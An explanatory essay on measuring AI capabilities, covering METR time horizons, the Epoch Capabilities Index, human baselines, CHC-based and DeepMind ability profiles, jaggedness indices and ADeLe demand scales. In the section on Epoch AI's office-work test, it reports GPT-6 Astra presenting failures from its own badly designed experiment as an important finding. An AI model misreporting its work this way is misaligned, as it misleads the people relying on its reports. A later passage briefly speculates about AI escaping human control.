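*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work shows much less progress. Naam compares figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI with METR-style horizons, which he extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These are not METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks may depend much more on background knowledge, so a large difference is not surprising.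 The gap between METR's contractors and maintainers could explain part of it.

As METR's defenders say, a constant gap would not change the slope. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had found similar trends on "messier" and tidier tasks, so the evidence conflicts. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference lasts, each kind of work will need its own doubling time as well as its own horizon.

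## Single indices fitted from benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from which Naam extrapolated his time horizons, gives each AI model a single score. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, but Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it, without using human results.

### Fitting models and benchmarks together

Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the ability-difficulty model to whole benchmarks:

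expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (the parameter *a* in the original formula). Two equally difficult benchmarks can have different slopes. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively.

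| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only the scores, not a model's release date or how much computation went into it.

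Models that took different tests can be compared if other models connect the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the framework, calls this stitching benchmarks together. In an invented example, an old model takes only benchmark X, a new model takes only benchmark Y, and a third model takes both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. On X, the old model scores 50 percent and the third model 73 percent, so the third model is 10 points more capable. On Y, the third model scores 50 percent and the new model 73 percent, so the new model is another 10 points ahead. The new model is therefore 20 points above the old one and should score 88 percent on X.

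Very high and very low scores are less useful for estimating a model's capability because a wide range of capabilities could produce them. In a toy calculation in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95 percent determines it only to within 4 points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent.

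### Where the numbers come from and why they move

The formula uses capability and difficulty only to compute the gap between them, so adding 50 points to every capability and difficulty would not change any expected score. Doubling every gap and halving every slope would not change the scores either. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two values to define the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

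The result is meant to be an interval scale, so ratios between scores mean nothing, as with IQ points. A gain of 10 points multiplies a model's ratio of marks earned to marks lost by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model started.

Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test because both try to capture a broad ability behind many tasks. An IQ of 100 is the average of a group of people, but both of the index's fixed points are AI models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) states that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for humans.

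Because the estimates depend on one another, a new result for one model can move the others. If a retest lowered the third model's score on X from 73 to 62 percent, that model would be only 5 points above the old model. The new model would also lose 5 points relative to the old one, even though nobody had retested it.

A model's published score can change. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in mid-September, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it as 169 in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 over the same weeks. New benchmark results are the most likely reason, since the index did not switch to a new statistical method until 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

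### Ranking models against each other

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in Mantell and Stewart's October figures, with GPT-6.1 Sol one point behind. The newsletter's 11 November issue gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score later in the month. Under the formula, a model at 174 should score about 91 percent on WeirdML and nearly 100 percent on ARC-AGI.

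Differences of a point or two mean little. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point is less than a month's progress. The 90 percent intervals for the leading models of that period were often three to five points wide.

Epoch AI also publishes scores for single fields, as described in *Domain-specific ECI*. To calculate them, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its results in that field alone. A model that scores 170 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general score of 170.

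GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall in September by two points, but Lee found that it led in mathematics and trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. This split is unlikely to be just noise, because Epoch AI had found that most generations of Claude did better in software, and worse in mathematics, than their general scores predicted. The field scores cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in software, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

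GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the top of the index. This gap matters to someone choosing a model for a particular job, but it is small compared with the difference between 2023 and 2026 models. A single number therefore puts models in a reasonable order, as one would expect from the strong general factor that Krakauer found.

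That order doesn't depend on people writing the questions. In one 2026 experiment, 11 models wrote yes-or-no questions for each other. They earned points for writing questions that divided the other models and for answering accurately with suitable confidence. In a version that let the models reason first, their scores correlated at 0.95 with the general factor in their ordinary benchmark results.

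Such a correlation still doesn't show where people rank, because the benchmarks that are hard for models are often not the ones that are hard for people. At the hardest difficulty of the video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17 percent, according to Mantell and Stewart, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent. But models score higher than specialists on GPQA's science questions.

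### Adding people to the index

In late August 2026, a group of researchers rebuilt the index with nine tiers of people added as test-takers, including average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts, top performers and committees of experts. They took the scores for these tiers from published human baselines.

No single ECI value fits the skilled generalists' scores on both ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond. On ARC-AGI, the skilled generalists were science and engineering graduates, who scored 98 percent. According to Epoch AI's curve for that benchmark, a model would need an ECI of about 164 to do as well, which is the ECI that Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model of 2026, had in September. On GPQA Diamond, the skilled generalists were people who had or were studying for PhDs in other fields. They scored 22 percent, well below the 39 percent scored by GPT-4, a model from 2023.

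For their one-dimensional version, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that are easy for humans, including ARC-AGI and VPCT, a test of physical intuition on which three volunteers had almost perfect scores. This makes a single scale fit better, but it removes some of the strongest evidence in people's favour. The remaining results, such as those on GPQA, then count for more in placing people on the scale, so people move down relative to machines. Leaving out GPQA and similar tests instead would have moved people up, even though the abilities of both people and machines would be the same.

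The human scores also have problems. The generalists scored 22 percent, which is worse than guessing, because GPQA Diamond contains only questions that most non-experts got wrong.

Each tier also combines different people. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the skilled generalist is the computer science PhD student Aschenbrenner mentioned, who scored 40 percent, and the domain expert is a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, who scored 90 percent. On other benchmarks, the domain expert is a biologist or a chemist. A model that ranks just below the domain expert tier might still know more than any one of these people, because none of them is an expert in all of these fields.

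### Four axes instead of one

The researchers' main version gives each test-taker four abilities. In outline, the formula becomes

expected score = floor + (1 − floor)/(1 + exp(−z))

where z is the weighted sum of the four abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, and the floor is the score expected from guessing, such as 25 percent on a test with four options. Each benchmark has its own four weights, so a puzzle can depend mainly on one ability and a software task on another. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not settle on an answer.

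They named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The table shows where the best models of August 2026 fell in six of the ten runs.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every tier |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
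| Legacy question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but nobody had tested current models |

On the same benchmarks, four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one axis did, by about 30 standard errors. This is strong evidence against a single dimension, but most of the test-takers were models, so some of the improvement probably comes from differences between models.

The positions of the human tiers are much less certain. Only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, different runs produced different axes. The researchers therefore assumed that a newer model in a family is usually better than its predecessor. They also required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability. That requirement is reasonable for knowledge of the expert's field, but there is no obvious reason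 why a chemist should do at least as well as an engineer on abstract puzzles.

Even with both assumptions, the other four runs explained the scores equally well but placed people differently. They placed people lower on agentic capabilities, so models would soon pass every tier, and higher on fluid intelligence, so the best models were still below the average human.

The six runs that agreed projected that models would match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027. The 95 percent intervals extend several years past the date for fluid intelligence and much further past the one for agentic capabilities. The estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, whose results in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that people's lead in fluid intelligence has shrunk.

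The models' lead in science is clearer, but the researchers attribute it more to broad recall than to the ability to do science. On one test of hazardous chemical knowledge, the best model scored 81 percent and chemists with PhDs scored 43 percent.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A good index should also predict results on work not used to calculate it. Epoch AI's test of models on its own office work provides a check. Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

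Epoch AI graded the models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. A score of 100 percent would mean that a model could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65 percent each.

In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

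On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the 17-point gap between 65 and 82 percent would correspond to about 4 ECI points, similar to the differences between fields. With WeirdML's shallower slope, it would correspond to about 11 ECI points, or more than nine months of progress. The scores are also noisy because each is an average over a few tasks with one attempt at each. Still, an employer who relied on the index would have expected the two models to do about equally well.

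The models' mistakes were often errors of judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so severely that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In November, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

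Models failed every task partly because of which tasks were in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models could take over much of the office's work while still failing everything left in the test.

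## Ability profiles based on theories of human cognition

Two models can tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index and still be good at different things. An ability profile shows that difference by scoring each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) both take their lists of abilities from research on human cognition. Both teams want to know how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean matching people across the whole range of thinking.

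### CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and each of those into narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Psychologists arrived at these divisions through factor analysis, the technique also used to derive g. They use it to find a smaller number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could produce the correlations between tests.

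Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vocabulary test and a general-knowledge test correlate at 0.7, two kinds of pattern puzzle correlate at 0.6, and each verbal test correlates with each puzzle at 0.35. If one factor produced these correlations, each would be the product of two loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on the factor. Then 0.7 × 0.6 would equal 0.35 × 0.35, because both products contain the same four loadings. The first is 0.42 and the second is about 0.12, so one factor is not enough. Two factors, one for knowledge and one for puzzles, fit if they correlate at about 0.54. In CHC terms, the four tests measure narrow abilities, the two factors are broad abilities, and g accounts for their correlation.

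In the 1940s Raymond Cattell proposed two general abilities in place of one: fluid intelligence, for solving unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, for using what one has learned. John Horn added more broad abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test scores that put g, a single general ability, at the top of a hierarchy of abilities. Kevin McGrew and others later merged the Cattell-Horn and Carroll schemes, and most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one person at a time now follow the merged scheme, at least implicitly.

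Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, call CHC "the most empirically validated model of human cognition". But the merger is awkward because Horn denied that g exists, and some psychologists doubt that scores for the broad abilities predict much beyond what g predicts.

### Scoring models against a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They adapt CHC into ten domains worth 10 points each. The table gives an example task from each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

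| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
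| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a flash of blue | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

They add the ten scores up, but recommend reporting the whole profile because a total can hide a crippling weakness.

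The definition is a list of tasks, and anyone can grade a model on them by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues set pass marks where suitable benchmarks exist. For example, a model earns both points for science by getting the top mark in AP exams for two of the three sciences. For inductive reasoning, they used two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. They gave each set in pictures and in words. In each format, a model gets one point if it beats half of people and two if it beats 90 percent. GPT-5 earned two of the four available points.

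The long-term memory tests first give the model something new to learn, such as a 3,000-word story, an invented cipher or the names of several cartoon aliens. The model must then answer questions in a new session, without external tools, after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. They could handle a lot of text within one conversation but had no reliable way to learn from it after training. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this limitation to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

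A model can score zero elsewhere in the profile and still have much of the ability being tested. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a model has to score above 80 percent on each of five benchmarks, so one that scored 79 percent on all five would get the same zero as one that cannot process images. GPT-4 got zero for theory of mind, although it had done well on false-belief tests. Passing required about 85 percent on one harder benchmark and about 88 percent on another, the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues take as the human level.

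The standard for a "well-educated adult" also changes from test to test. Speed tests use the average performance of such adults, Raven's matrices use percentiles of a human population, and AP exams use the marks of high-school students who chose the subject. The mathematics section includes multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 points would represent someone who had mastered every dimension, which is more than a college degree implies. Many graduates would probably score well below 100, so GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean it is 57 percent of the way to matching a typical graduate.

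These results are old, but in August 2026 the definition's official page, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score above zero in at least one area where GPT-5 scored zero. GPT-5 failed a card-sorting test in which the player has to infer a rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that ability to ARC-AGI-3, the games in which GPT-6 Astra usually beat the median person.

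### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues draw on neuroscience, cognitive science and psychological testing. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

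Their protocol has three stages. Researchers first test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and the system's developers should never have had access to them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults, which should be demographically representative of those who have at least finished upper secondary school (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty.

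Burnell and colleagues illustrate ability profiles with three invented systems and report no scores for real ones. The first system is below the human median on at least one faculty and would probably struggle with some ordinary work. The second is above the median on all ten faculties. The third is at the 99th percentile on all ten, although the figure shows it beating everyone in the human sample. They note that beating everyone would be a somewhat stronger standard, but that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to estimate.

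Even the middle system would be better rounded than most people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in eleven would be. So a system could be more capable than the typical adult for most purposes without matching this profile.

Several faculties lacked the tests needed to measure a real system. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to design some on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. It offered $200,000 in prizes and covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the entrant zxsimon reports that a two-person team won a prize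 for a benchmark of executive functions. The prizes reward only the design of a test, so researchers would still have to give it to a representative sample of adults to convert a model's score into one of DeepMind's percentiles.

### Where the two lists differ

Both lists have ten entries, but they divide the mind differently.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
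| Mathematics | A domain of its own | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
| World knowledge | A domain of its own | Part of memory |
| Working memory | A domain of its own | Part of executive functions |
| Speed | A domain of its own | Measured alongside every faculty |
| Planning | 1 point within reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Social abilities | Spread over several domains | A faculty of its own |
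| Metacognition | No domain | A faculty of its own |
| Bodily movement | Excluded | Part of generation |
| The human | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| The result | Points for passing tests | A percentile for each faculty |

These choices affect how good a model looks. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30 of the 100 points in the first list, and GPT-5 earned 29 of them. The second list has no separate faculty for any of the three, so the same strengths would make up less of the model's profile.

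Metacognition is probably the most important difference. Models did much of the work competently in the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set and in Epoch AI's tests on its own office work, but they misjudged the value of what they had produced. Burnell and colleagues list the relevant skills, including noticing one's own errors and estimating how likely an answer is to be correct. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to measuring these skills in their test of whether a model invents facts, which GPT-5 failed. But that test concerns factual recall, and a model could pass it without being able to tell a good research design from a poor one.

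Burnell and colleagues also criticise earlier frameworks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Burnell's protocol would provide those comparisons, but it would require a large study each time the tasks change. Hendrycks and colleagues have the advantage of having scored two real models.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Factor analysis groups abilities by how people differ. If nearly all adults can do something about equally well, their test scores barely vary, so that ability cannot show up as a factor, even though a machine might lack it. Two abilities that are correlated in people may be unrelated in a model.

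In the auditory processing part of its profile, GPT-5 earned all four points for transcribing speech but none for a set of tasks that includes repeating nonsense words and judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who could transcribe a conversation in a noisy pub could almost certainly judge the rhymes. Psychologists can estimate a person's broad ability from a few narrow tests because people's narrow abilities are correlated. GPT-5's score of 6 out of 10 for auditory processing doesn't support that inference, so an evaluator has to test each narrow ability separately.

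Statistical evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In the four-axis version of Epoch AI's index, one axis resembled fluid intelligence, but the axes for agentic work and old question-answering tests matched no broad ability in CHC. The axes varied between runs, so they can't readily replace the human list.

Burnell and colleagues reply that their taxonomy covers only what a system can do, not how it does it. They expect some human categories to be irrelevant to machines and call the list a starting point. This is a good defence of using the list as a checklist. If most adults can remember a new colleague's name for two days and a model cannot, that is a real difference, whether or not memory is a separate component of the model. It is a weaker defence of using a low score to diagnose what is wrong with a model, because a single fault might lower the model's scores for attention,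 memory and planning.

Models can also do things that people cannot. Language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some systems generate images or measure distances with laser pulses. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it, but they leave most such abilities to later versions of their framework. Hendrycks and colleagues give points for generating pictures, as a rough substitute for human imagination. But their mathematics score stops at 10, which GPT-5 already has, so a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis could score no higher.

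That limit is reasonable for judging whether AI has matched people, but it could be seriously misleading for judging danger, because a system might be able to design a pathogen while still failing at mazes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately and note that such systems could arrive before AGI.

### Tools and surrounding software

A calculator does not count towards its user's IQ, but the boundary between an AI system and its tools is less clear. Many agents, for example, save notes to a file and reread them in the next session. Anyone giving such an agent the memory tests would have to decide whether the file is part of its memory or an external tool.

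Hendrycks and colleagues would probably exclude help from tools. They use the term "capability contortions" for relying on a strength to cover a weakness, such as putting a whole project into a model's context (the text it can take in at once) because the model cannot learn the project permanently. They also ban internet search when they test whether a model invents facts, because search would hide how unreliable the model's own recall is. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the complete system, including its built-in tools, since that is what people use and developers often don't disclose what is inside it. They concede that the same model will then look more intelligent in better software, and that a history test with internet access no longer measures memory.

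An agent with a good notebook could score zero for long-term memory if the test forbids tools and beat most people if it allows them. Both results would be correct, but a developer looking for the model's weaknesses needs the first, and a customer deciding whether to buy the agent needs the second. Both would have little use for a profile that doesn't state its rules on tools.

### What a weak faculty predicts

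Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how the faculties they list relate to performance at real work, as psychologists have for g. They think a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social cognition will probably do badly in complicated dealings with people. But they recommend testing a system on the actual job before deploying it, whatever its profile.

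AI systems' lack of long-term memory shows how hard such predictions are. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that long contexts could not make up for it on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A year later, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish software tasks that take a person a working week. This counts less against their claim than it seems to, because METR's tasks do not need the kind of background knowledge that made its own maintainers so much faster than contractors. People build up such knowledge over months, and a system without long-term memory would have to get it another way. The lack of memory may therefore be a serious handicap in a permanent job but hardly matter in a self-contained project.

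An average score for a faculty can also hide inconsistent performance. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that checks whether models can answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If its errors are independent, a model with a 95 percent chance of answering a question correctly has only a 77 percent chance of getting it right five times in a row. Burnell and colleagues treat such variation as noise around an ability score, but for users it is often the main problem.

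### Measuring the unevenness itself

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, also from Google DeepMind, propose measuring how uneven a profile is. They first express each result as a distance from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Morris and colleagues limit z to a fixed range, such as −3 to 3, so that one extremely superhuman skill cannot dominate the result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the limited values. It is zero for a system that is equally far above people at everything, and also for one equally far below them. To illustrate the index, they calculate it for two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

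| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the puzzles. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two scores. The human mathematics scores come from competition entrants, while the human puzzle scores come from a broader group. A perfect 15 out of 15 in the competition would give a z of only 2.5, so a model that solved open problems would look no more jagged than one that only got full marks. An index that falls over time may therefore mean that the tests have become too easy to measure the models' strongest abilities.

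Morris and colleagues argue that such profiles would make AI safer because an average hides combinations of strengths and weaknesses that matter. One model might be very persuasive but often wrong, while another might be good at hacking and easy to trick into misuse. They also recommend watching a model's weakest abilities, its "floor", which the 2023 *Levels of AGI* paper uses to decide how general a system is. A serious attack usually requires several skills, so a rising floor could give early warning even if no single skill looks alarming. A very uneven system may depend on people to fill its gaps, and so be less likely to escape human control. These hypotheses are plausible, but Morris and colleagues say they still need testing.

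The argument that ability profiles would help users is simpler. People who see a model do something brilliant tend to overestimate what else it can do, and then check its work less carefully. Morris and colleagues suggest publishing profiles with each model and having models warn users about tasks they do badly, though they admit that the extra information might confuse people. Categories such as writing or coding may also help customers more than cognitive faculties would, although lists of practical skills can be very long (one European list has about 14,000).

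In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) similarly concludes, on economic grounds, that companies selling AI should report performance by task category so that each organisation can weight the results for its own work. The publisher that wants an editor and the institute that wants theorems could then use the same profiles to choose different models.

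## Calibrating each ability against the human population

An ability profile can compare a system's strengths only if the scores have a common unit. Suppose a model reaches level 3 in both reasoning and memory. If one person in three can do a level-3 reasoning task but only one in 300 can do a level-3 memory task, the model's reasoning is ordinary and its memory is exceptional, even though a chart would show them as equal. DeepMind's percentiles would solve this problem, but they require researchers to test a representative sample of adults on every new set of tasks. It takes less work to rate how demanding each question is, then estimate what share of people can meet each level of demand.

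### How ADeLe rates questions and models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions on 18 scales using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people think, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes a competent person to answer ("volume"), both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or above, and a rubric describes every level with examples.

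GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and discussed large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that make no higher demand on any other scale and plot the share the model gets right at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which a fitted curve crosses 50 percent. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and correctly answered 62 percent of the questions used for that estimate. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower that share below 40 percent but leave the ability at 4.3. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's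 ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

The ratings help explain why studies disagree about whether models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on a much more demanding one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), an article on the study's publication in *Nature*, concludes that AI can reason "but only to a point".

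The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that uses only a question's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

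| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Language model trained on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| New tasks | 81% | 79% |
| New benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

The ratings are most useful where the questions are least familiar, although predictions for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, scored 85 percent on familiar tasks and only 71 percent on new benchmarks. Microsoft reports about 88 percent "accuracy" on unfamiliar tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 paper gives almost the same figures for those two models, but on familiar tasks and using the ranking measure in the table. Its figures for new benchmarks are 83 and 82 percent.

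### From a level to a share of the world's people

These results concern only AI models. To relate the levels to people, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb. They had roughly matched the levels of knowledge to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. From statistics on how many people reach each stage, they judged that about one person in 10 could answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. They applied the same rule to all the other scales.

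The rule fits one of their own examples badly. They suggest that a standard false-belief test might be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that only one person in 1,000 could pass it, but most children over about four can.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace the rule with estimates. They start with text-only questions with known human success rates. These come from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the ICAR reasoning tests, a reasoning test that the UK Biobank health study gave to middle-aged and older adults, and a set of questions that 189 people in the US and UK answered. A language model rates each question's demands using ADeLe's rubrics.

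Romero and colleagues then ask five language models to convert each success rate into one for the whole world. In one PISA question, for example, students calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his pace and a formula. Of the 15-year-olds in the PISA sample, 19 percent got it right. The models estimate the chance that a random person in the world would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other differences.

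The last step turns the estimated share of people who succeed, p, into a level:

L = −log_B(p)

This is the same as p = 1/Bᴸ, so the base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb used a base of 10 for every scale. Romero and colleagues estimate a base for each scale from the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They average the questions' estimated difficulty, in powers of ten, at each rated level and fit a straight line with slope m to the averages. The base is 10ᵐ.

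The base is about 5.1 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, so level 3 corresponds to about one person in 133 (5.1³) for knowledge and about one in 33,000 (32³) for volume. On this calculation, a model at level 3 on both scales would be far more exceptional, compared with people, at long tasks than in its knowledge.

However, the formula assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0, whereas the fitted lines start elsewhere. The published slopes and starting points together give quite different shares of people at level 3.

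| Scale | Base | Level 3 from the base alone | Level 3 from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 270 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 56 |

According to the lines, level 3 is about 10 times rarer in volume than in knowledge. The bases alone give a figure of about 250 times, so anyone who uses the calibration to compare abilities also needs the starting points.

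No single base suits every scale. A base near 1 means that people found higher-rated questions hardly any harder. Romero and colleagues suggest adjusting the levels on such scales and finding harder questions for the top levels. On the scale for understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, with more people estimated to succeed as the rated demand rises. The researchers attribute this to having too few questions at levels 3 and 4. Judging by the false-belief example, another possible cause is that the rubric gives high ratings to questions people find easy.

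### How accurate the estimates are

Nobody knows what share of the world's people could answer these questions, so Romero and colleagues could not check the estimates directly. Instead, they tested a smaller extrapolation by giving the models the success rate of one group, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asking for the rate in the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. The models' estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on the ICAR tests and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

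For comparison, assuming that the whole sample did as well as the group gives an average error of about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The language models were clearly useful on ICAR, but on TIMSS three of the five did worse than this assumption, and the best improved on it by less than a point.

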